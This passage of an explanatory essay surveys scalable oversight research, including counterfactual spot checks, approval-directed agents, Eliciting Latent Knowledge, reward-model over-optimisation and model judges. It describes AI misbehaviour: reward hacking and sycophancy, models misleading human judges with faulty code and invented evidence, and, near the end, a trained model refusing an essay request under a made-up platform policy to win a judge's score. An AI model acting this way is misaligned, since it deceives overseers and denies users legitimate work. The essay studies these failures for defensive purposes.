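3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what she would say if it had come up heads, and acts on that prediction.

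A million decisions lead to ten consultations. An overseer who spent two hours on each consultation would work for 20 hours, whereas spending one minute on every decision would take about nine years of full-time work. Because there is so much time for each answer, the overseer could also be a group. Christiano mentions a whole democracy as an extreme example.

Flipping a coin to decide which cases the overseer sees makes predictions of her judgement testable. Nobody can observe what she would have said about a case she never saw. But if the system can't predict how the coin will land, the cases she sees are no different on average from the ones she doesn't, so its predictions can be checked against the answers she gives when consulted.

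The third step also means that her real verdict never decides the case she is judging, because the system acts on the prediction even when the coin comes up heads. She can change only later decisions, by correcting the predictor. That may be acceptable for a bank that will process a thousand similar payments next week, but it offers little protection where a single mistake is irreversible, as it could be with the war-making systems among Christiano's opening examples.

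### Why the machine still has to ask

Christiano gives two reasons why the chance of a consultation can't fall to zero. The first is that an overseer consulted once a century would forget how to do the job. He considers this a weak constraint, because one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day, or even a month, from thousands of machines, and each machine would rarely need to consult them.

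The other reason is that the predictor needs examples to learn from. How many it needs depends on how much it can learn from other evidence. If someone says "Please be careful with those boxes", a capable system can infer that she would object to a plan that involves dropping them, even if it has never seen her reject such a plan. A weaker system might need to consult her regularly, although many similar machines could share her answers.

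Christiano adds a third consideration in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a related essay from 2014. He writes that when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes make the system consult her even if it already knows what she wants. If the system asks only when it is unsure, it will never ask when it is confident and wrong, which is when she most needs to hear from it. A system that has learned to ask before any high-stakes action will also ask in those cases.

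This is a good reason to keep collecting real verdicts from an overseer who has become almost perfectly predictable, and not to rely on the coin alone to collect them. At 0.001 per cent, the coin would almost certainly miss any particular dangerous decision, so the overseer would need a separate rule requiring the machine to send her high-stakes decisions and wait for her answer.

### Wrong predictions and wrong overseers

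According to Christiano, whenever a system with a strong predictor fails, either the predictor was wrong about what the person would say or the person would have made the same mistake. Suppose the bank's program lets through a payment to a swindler. If the reviewer would have refused it, the predictor failed, and training it on more of her verdicts might help. If she would have approved it even after two hours of enquiries, asking her would not have stopped the payment.

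A weak predictor will make mistakes that any person would catch. Christiano defends the approach on the grounds that these mistakes come from misunderstanding the overseer, not from pursuing something she doesn't want. That is somewhat reassuring, but a customer who loses a payment is harmed either way.

Predictions could even improve on real oversight, because the system can predict the verdict a reviewer would reach after careful thought rather than in a hurry. Suppose a reviewer's quick answers match what she would conclude after two hours of thought in 85 per cent of cases, and the system's predictions match it in 95 per cent. The predictions are then a better guide to her considered view than her own quick answers.

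Christiano proposed testing this by recording the circumstances of real decisions, having people deliberate about them at length, and checking whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot came closer to the conclusions they reached. If the AI did, he thought the objection to automated decisions would be much weaker. He applied this argument even to autonomous weapons, since soldiers decide quickly and under emotional pressure. He worried more that such weapons would make killing cheaper and less risky for those who order it.

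Christiano's test resembles Goldberg's comparison of clinicians with models of those clinicians, except that Goldberg had the patients' actual diagnoses, while Christiano's benchmark is what people conclude after long thought. A system can pass Christiano's test and still be wrong when long thought would not uncover the relevant fact.

More deliberation isn't always better. In the 2014 essay, Christiano warns that someone who thought about a question for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that she was living in a simulation. He suggests instead predicting what a person would say after a few hours at her desk under normal conditions. Somebody can also check this prediction, because a real person can spend those hours.

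### The same scheme as ordinary machine learning

The proposal is less strange than the coin makes it look. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares it with the usual way of building a classifier, in which developers label some examples, train a system on them and then use it. The system can fail because the world changes, so that last year's examples of fraud no longer resemble this year's. It can also fail because it has learned a pattern that holds only in the training examples.

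Developers already keep collecting labels after the system is in use, and they try to make the training examples resemble the real cases. Christiano's scheme takes both remedies as far as they can go. Any live case may become a training case, depending on a coin flipped only after the system has made its prediction. If the system can't predict the flip, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases used to train it and the other cases it handles, so good behaviour on the training cases implies good behaviour on the rest. This guarantee covers only average behaviour, and checking ten cases in a million provides very little evidence about rare disasters.

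Christiano thought this much rigour would usually be unnecessary. He cared more that a very robust solution exists and takes fairly few resources. This suggests that misleading patterns and outdated data need not make supervised learning fail, even in very powerful systems.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) connected the scheme with Stuart Armstrong's work on "oracles", systems that only answer questions. Dai adds a condition that Christiano's description leaves open: the system's output must not influence whoever produces the training labels, which here are the ten verdicts.

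Otherwise the system can score well by making predictions that come true because people believe them. One reader of Dai's post gives the example of an oracle that everyone trusts. It announces that a company's shares will collapse by the end of the day, and they collapse because everyone sells. A sentencing tool could create the same kind of feedback loop.

Hiding a system's prediction from its overseer may not be enough to keep her verdict blind. The same reader points out that several organisations might run oracles, each with its own coin. A person who has not seen her own system's prediction may have seen another system's, and the oracles would then learn from one another. An overseer who asks a chatbot for a second opinion before giving her "blind" verdict would create the same problem.

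### Agents that choose what the overseer would approve

The 2014 essay takes the idea further by letting predicted approval alone determine what a system does. Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the system Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. When playing chess, Arthur makes the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the moves that win.

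Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by whichever of the two is less capable. If Arthur knows exactly what Hugh will say, he is in effect following Hugh's instructions. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected such a system to fail more gently than one that pursues a badly specified goal.

The machine's choices depend heavily on what the overseer's ratings measure. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Arthur's prediction is reasonable, but Hugh's ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be.

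Hugh can fix this with ratings that reflect the stakes. If he gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, 1 for a safe crossing and 0.995 for an unnecessary detour, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. A bank that trains a predictor on simple approvals and refusals has the same problem, because the program can learn which answer is more likely but not how much the reviewer would mind if that answer were wrong.

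A more basic worry is that Arthur could raise Hugh's ratings by deceiving him. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) follows an earlier analysis by the researcher Abram Demski, in which whether this would work depends on when Hugh gives his rating. (IDA is a family of training methods that Christiano proposed for building such agents, and which Byrnes doubts would work.) A system that seeks a high rating from Hugh after it acts could get one by brainwashing him. But if the present Hugh evaluates the plan beforehand, he will rate "brainwash Hugh" very badly.

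No real person could evaluate plans as fast as a machine generates them, so a learned imitation of Hugh has to do it. Byrnes takes two problems with this from Demski's analysis. The imitation may judge plans differently from the real Hugh, and it is limited by what Hugh knows. If a machine is working on nanotechnology that no human understands, an accurate imitation of Hugh won't understand it either. Byrnes offers no solution to these problems, but notes that people sometimes behave like approval-directed agents. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to deceive that friend even when the deception would win the friend's praise.

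Google DeepMind researchers have tested a training method built on a similar idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the reward for its current action plus the rewards it can expect later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the current action will be. The estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards. A multi-step plan can then earn a reward only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

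In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, even if they weren't thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with the new method had a lower measured reward but did much better on the withheld tests.

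Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can keep a system from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Their method would not have taught that move, because an overseer would not have approved it. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose potential for harm they considered limited. A system trained this way can also still earn approval for a single action that looks good to the overseer but isn't.

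### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine that remaining case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond's room through a camera but doesn't know how to use the machinery, so an AI system operates it.

One part of the vault's system predicts what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People watch some of these predicted videos and say whether they like the outcome. Another part learns to predict what people would say, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good verdict. Even if the system always predicts these verdicts correctly, the search may still choose actions that replace the diamond with a fake, or that make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

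In Christiano's earlier terms, this is a mistake the overseer would have made anyway. But the search makes such mistakes far more common than they would be if the system chose plans at random. Suppose there are a million possible plans, of which 100 really protect the diamond, 900 only make it look safe, and the rest visibly fail. The overseer would judge 99.91 per cent of the plans correctly. But the system chooses only among the 1,000 that look good, and if it picks one of those at random, it will lose the diamond nine times out of ten.

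The model seems to have the information the overseer lacks. To predict correctly that a disabled camera will keep showing a diamond, the model must somewhere represent that something has happened to the camera. Christiano and colleagues call this *latent knowledge*. If the overseer could ask the model whether the diamond was still in the room and get an honest answer, she could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

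They therefore add a *reporter*, a component that reads the model's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the right answer. For example, a much weaker AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

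But two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the model corresponds to the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the model tracks what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator locates the diamond and determines whether it is inside the vault or in a thief's bag. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

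| What happens | Used in training? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| An expert thief takes it after faking the video | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers in every training case, so their scores are identical and provide no basis for choosing between them. They differ only where people are fooled, which is where the owner needs the reporter. If the people who label the training cases sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

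Christiano's coin would not help here. Suppose it selects a real case in which the expert thief has faked the video. The overseer studies the video for two hours and concludes that the diamond is safe. The simulator's answer then counts as right and the translator's as wrong, so the spot check pushes the system towards the overseer's mistake. Random consultations can reveal that a predictor has predicted the overseer's judgement wrongly, but someone has to open the vault and test the stone to find out whether her judgement is itself mistaken.

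### Three remedies and what could defeat them

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a method for training the reporter, and a "breaker" tries to describe a situation in which that method would produce a human simulator. The situation has to be plausible but doesn't have to be likely, because the goal is a method that works in the worst case.

An obvious remedy is to use better judges. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool other people, and then label the cases truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will therefore get the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all 100, will get it right. It will still miss any weakness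 that no human would think of.

AI assistants could help people understand more. The breaker replies that training a model to predict something may cost much less than explaining it to a person. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost far less to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. An assistant that taught people everything the vault's model had learned could cost many times more than the model itself, so developers might skip it.

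In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas, and some entrants proposed to extend this remedy indefinitely. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, they would train a model on the verdicts of a series of overseers, each more careful than the last, and hope that it would extrapolate from them to the truth. But the model might instead learn to imitate an even more careful overseer who still misses certain kinds of tampering.

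Numbering the overseers doesn't solve this. The model could learn what people would actually have recorded for each number. If someone asked about overseer number one million, who never existed, the most likely explanation for that number might be a typing error. Christiano's loop avoids this problem by predicting only deliberation that a real person sometimes carries out, which also limits it to what that person would notice.

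Another remedy keeps the same training cases but penalises complicated reporters. A human simulator needs a model of how people understand the world, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the machine's concepts and ours. If the dictionary is shorter than the model, the penalty favours the honest translator. The remedy fails if the machine's concepts are so numerous, or so far from human ones, that the dictionary becomes longer.

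The third remedy is to penalise reporters that rely on the later stages of the model's calculation. The theft happens before the video that hides it, so a translator could often answer as soon as the model had predicted that the thief would take the diamond. A simulator would have to wait for the model to predict the rest of the video, because the thief's fake screen might later rip and reveal the theft.

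To defeat this, the breaker imagines a very competent thief who fakes the video first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the thief has compromised the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet certain whether the thief will take it. In this case, a reporter can work out what people will believe sooner than it can work out what is true.

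The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the organisation had already listed. The organisation then described new counterexamples to the main families of winning ideas.

These counterexamples show that nobody can guarantee that training will produce an honest reporter, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would generalise honestly, because translating what the model already represents may be the most natural way to answer. But the owner of the vault couldn't tell from the reporter's answers whether it had generalised honestly.

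### A proof about feedback

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues formulated the argument mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what affects what. Some points stand for facts about the world, some for a system's decisions, and some for the reward for those decisions. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the system can observe that fact when it decides.

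The main example is a system that answers questions about the weather. The system and its developers see the same measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so it is a *latent* variable for the developers. The system may be able to infer sunshine from its effect on the measurements, but sunshine can't directly affect the reward, because the developers can't reward an answer for matching something they never observe.

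The paper separates two properties that people easily run together. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. It is *honest* if it is the system's own best guess, meaning that for a question about Y, the answer y satisfies

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′,

where P is the probability according to the system's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99 per cent accuracy rate and repeats one of the linesman's rare mistakes is honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two properties coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations settle the answer. Rewarding true answers would then seem to be a way of training honesty.

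The trouble is that an evaluator has to decide which answers are true. The paper uses the term *evaluation simulator* for a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. This is a broader version of the human simulator, because the evaluator could also be a machine or an institution.

One of the paper's theorems covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. Suppose a system judges whether pieces of code are correct, and the engineer who marks its answers overlooks a particular kind of fault nine times out of ten. A system that recognises the fault is marked right 90 per cent of the time if it calls the code correct, and 10 per cent if it reports the fault. If the engineer instead marked one answer in ten wrongly at random, the system would still do better by reporting the fault. Random mistakes are therefore fairly harmless, but if the mistakes are predictable enough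 to change which answer is rewarded most, every system that performs optimally is dishonest.

This goes further than Cronbach and Gleser's warning about simulating judges who share a misconception, because the machine may have more accurate information than its judges, and training teaches it not to report that information. The theorem also applies to Christiano's coin when the coin selects cases where the overseer is predictably fooled.

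The main theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right during training but would make mistakes elsewhere. The proof compares a system that always aims to give the answer most likely to be true with one that always aims to give the answer the evaluator will believe. Both give the same answers when the evaluator is right, so the second system performs perfectly in training. If the training method does not favor one perfectly performing system over another, it may produce the second, which will repeat the evaluator's mistakes outside training.

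According to the abstract, no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect. The proof is short, and its central idea was already in the 2021 report. The paper adds a precise statement of the conditions, which makes it easier to see where a solution could still exist.

### What the theorem leaves open

According to the theorem, training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but the theorem doesn't specify how likely this is. A method that produced honest systems 99 times out of 100 would be consistent with it, though the developers would still need a way to recognise the exception.

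The theorem also assumes indifference. The paper calls a method indifferent between two systems if, as far as its developers know, it could produce either. In practice, training algorithms tend to find some solutions more easily than others. If researchers could show that a particular algorithm reliably finds direct translators, the theorem would not apply to it, even if all the feedback concerned behaviour. The penalties on complicated reporters were attempts to make training favour direct translators. The theorem also doesn't apply where the evaluator is never wrong, as with a program that checks arithmetic.

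In other respects the paper makes the problem easier than it is likely to be. It assumes that people and the machine divide the world into the same variables, so that "diamond" means the same thing to both. Christiano and colleagues saw a mismatch between human and machine concepts as one of the main difficulties.

The most direct way around the theorem is to examine a model's internal calculations as well as its behaviour. A human simulator and a direct translator give the same answers in training but calculate them differently, so a method that could read the calculations might tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such interpretability methods to provide feedback during training, but it isn't yet clear that AI systems have beliefs in a form that anyone could read.

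Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest had already proposed recognising a human simulator by its resemblance to other models that predict human behaviour. The organisation warned that training might produce a simulator with scrambled workings, which would hide the resemblance. Such a simulator could still be simpler than an honest translator, in which case training might produce it instead.

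Researchers can test whether anything like this happens in real models. Friedl and colleagues recommend experiments on models with hidden knowledge, to see whether a given method reveals it. If the experimenters planted the knowledge themselves, they would know the right answers and could keep them out of training.

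## Reward models that stand in for human raters

Besides the coin thought experiment, Christiano helped develop a practical way to train machines on predicted verdicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs tasks that are hard to define with a formula, such as doing a backflip. Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error over hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could rate. So people judged a small sample, and a second program learned to predict their judgements of the rest. Developers of language models adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and call the second program a *reward model*.

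### From comparisons to scores

In the 2017 experiments, a contractor watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. With a language model, the rater reads two answers to the same question. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the *Bradley–Terry formula*, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

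P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot why the bank refused her card. Answer A tells her how to find out, and answer B mostly apologises. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73 per cent. Equal scores would give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 would give 95 per cent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

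Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If A's score is 1 above B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when she picks B. After a B choice, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. If nine raters in ten prefer A, the average penalty is lowest when A's score is ln 9, or about 2.2, above B's.

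Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, since adding 10 to every score would leave its predictions of which answer raters will choose unchanged. The model can therefore learn that one answer is better than another without learning whether either is good enough to send. The size of the difference reflects how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, not how much the choice matters. If every rater slightly prefers one answer's tone, that answer gets a much higher score, even if it contains a dangerous mistake that nobody noticed.

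Christiano and colleagues trained their robots with 700 human comparisons per task, which took less than an hour at four seconds each. Across all their experiments, people rated less than 1 per cent of what the systems did. A reward model trained on those ratings scored the rest, so a habit among the raters, such as preferring longer answers, would affect far more cases than they saw.

The predictor also influenced which cases people saw. The researchers trained several reward models at once and asked raters about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. The method also has the weakness that Christiano noticed in systems that request human input only when they are uncertain.

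### Predicted approval rises and real approval falls

A developer can use a reward model in two main ways to search for answers that it predicts people will like. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this search goes too far. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, searched for answers that the small models scored highly, and then scored those answers with the large one.

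At first both scores rose. Beyond a certain point, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell, which is known as *over-optimisation*. For best-of-n, a simple formula described the large model's score:

real approval = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β is smaller for larger reward models. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

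| Answers written per question (n) | Distance (d) | Real approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

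Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an equally variable random error. An answer that scores 4 points above average can then be expected to be only 2 points better than average, because half of its advantage is luck. Picking high scores would still improve quality, but by less than the difference in scores. Gao and colleagues think real approval falls mainly because the search reaches answers unlike any in the training comparisons. If longer answers were always better in those comparisons, the reward model may have learned to reward length, and the search will find answers so long that no rater would want them.

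High accuracy on ordinary answers therefore offers limited protection. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward model can be accurate on average while training steers towards the answers it overrates. The search for vault plans in the previous section likewise steered towards a human overseer's rare mistakes.

### How far a set of comparisons can go

The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, but researchers have since found the same pattern with newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it even when developers train the language model directly on raters' choices, with no separate reward model.

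One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons from people throughout training. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that this stopped their systems from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, should raise the final score by βd ln k, so going from two rounds to four would help only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

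Another remedy is to stop early, but Gao and colleagues could not say exactly how the safe stopping point depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed an answer. In their model, the improvement in real approval can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is the smaller, the developer has stopped too early and wasted some of what the raters revealed. If K is the larger, further training can no longer raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

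The logarithm appears because choosing an answer resembles picking the tallest person in a crowd. The tallest of 1,000 people is usually not much taller than the tallest of 100. With p = 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 10 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, and the pattern accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. The theory unrealistically treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to that of the others, but the close fit suggests that this doesn't matter much.

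A company that already has many comparisons therefore has little reason to buy ten times as many of the same kind. It might do better to spend the money on comparisons made more carefully, particularly if its raters make mistakes.

### When the prediction is right and the rater is wrong

In both studies the large reward model is right by definition, so the only possible error is a smaller model mispredicting it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a separate problem with real raters, who sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. More comparisons of the same kind then teach the model to reward the raters' mistakes, much as training could produce a reporter that says what people would believe.

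In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained language models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions from each task, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The 35 story judges were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 programming judges were students with experience in the programming language.

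Training made people approve more answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. But the model's faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests the judges wrote. In the story task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

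The programming experiment shows how accurate prediction can cause harm. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Passing these tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. Whether a program really worked correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49. Training the model on this reward produced programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones.

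The story results are much less convincing. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models did not receive the stories. The language model received only the opening of each story, which in about 87 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could get a higher reward only by learning to sound correct. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but those judges had other aids, such as a tool for checking quotations.

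Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used the general reward model, this time with complete stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, where they found a milder flaw. The software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

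The original study therefore shows what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward can check the facts, but it probably overstates the effect of ordinary RLHF. The programming result is stronger, though it is based on ten students. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead of predicted approval. Correctness improved, and the models misled people far less often.

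Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem by reading the model's internal activity. The method they used had earlier identified faulty code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. Experiments with planted knowledge, like those that Friedl and colleagues recommend, may therefore make such methods look better than they are at detecting faults that arise by accident.

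### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025 through an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

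OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe, and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company called this an early assessment, and it changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the buttons.

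If OpenAI's explanation is right, the users' verdicts were real and the training predicted them well enough, but people sometimes reward an agreeable answer that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", that is, on hasty verdicts rather than the considered ones it wanted.

The checks before release mostly missed the problem. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so a model that had learned to win such ratings would naturally do well. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers and released the update.

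Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and other measurements look good. This seems sensible, because testers who talk to a model at length can notice things that a thumbs-up doesn't record.

### The case for language models as judges

If hurried raters reward flattery and miss mistakes, a developer might replace them with a language model that follows written instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) say that a model judge can assess many kinds of behaviour and weigh competing aims, without anyone having to design a separate reward for each task. They also consider it natural for developers to use one generation of models to judge the next.

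A company can also publish written principles, debate them and change them in one place, whereas the standards of several hundred hired raters exist mostly in the raters' heads. A model judge then applies the same text to every answer, so judgements don't vary because one rater is tired or has different tastes from another.

Some evidence suggests that model judges are more consistent than human raters. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation, the ratings of three model judges had an average correlation of 0.83 with one another, compared with about 0.71 among three people. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which measured the stance of written answers, the difference was negligible, at 0.79 for models and 0.77 for people.

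Model judges also agree with people fairly well. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people and a model whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The model agreed with individual people in 86.7 per cent of cases, and people agreed with one another in 88.9 per cent. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), agreement between a model judge and a group of five experts fell within the range of agreement among the experts.

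But some of these comparisons make the model judges look better than they are. In *M-GATE*, the average rating of the three judges correlated at 0.78 with the average rating of the three people, compared with 0.71 between individual people. Averaging raises the correlation by removing noise, as it did with Goldberg's 29 psychologists. If the people differed only by random noise, the averages of two separate panels of three people would correlate at 3 × 0.71/(1 + 2 × 0.71), or 0.88. By that standard, the model judges agree with the people noticeably less than a second human panel would.

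Agreement between model judges and people also varies greatly with the quality being rated. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), their ratings of single answers had a correlation of 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Deference is close to sycophancy, the problem with the GPT-4o update, so a model judge might have been poor at detecting that problem.

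A judge's consistency can even be a disadvantage during training. The theorem about fallible evaluators in the previous section implies that a judge's mistakes do more harm when they are predictable.

### What happens when a model judge provides the reward

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested model judges as a source of reward for general requests, where no program can check the answer. As in Gao's experiments, a stronger model stood in for human raters. This model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to predict its scores. Liu and colleagues then trained other language models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

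Models trained against the judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned almost perfect scores from them, but their ratings from the stronger model fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving the judge a detailed list of criteria for each request, which is close to what written principles are meant to do, didn't prevent it either.

Other judges had learned to reason before scoring, by copying the stronger model's reasoning. Models trained against these judges kept earning higher scores from the stronger model too, with a sharp rise after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps. When the researchers read the answers, the rise no longer looked like success.

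One request was for a 350-word essay on the habits a person should change to become successful. The trained model refused, claiming that the platform's policy forbade it to write text. It then added a line suggesting that its response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct and an invented policy banning this kind of essay. The stronger model gave such answers high scores. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected, and rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against it didn't help.

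The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compared answers, the trained model scored 89.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 per cent, despite having only 8 billion parameters. Newer judges may well detect this trick, but a high score from a second judge is weak evidence of quality if it shares a weakness with the first.

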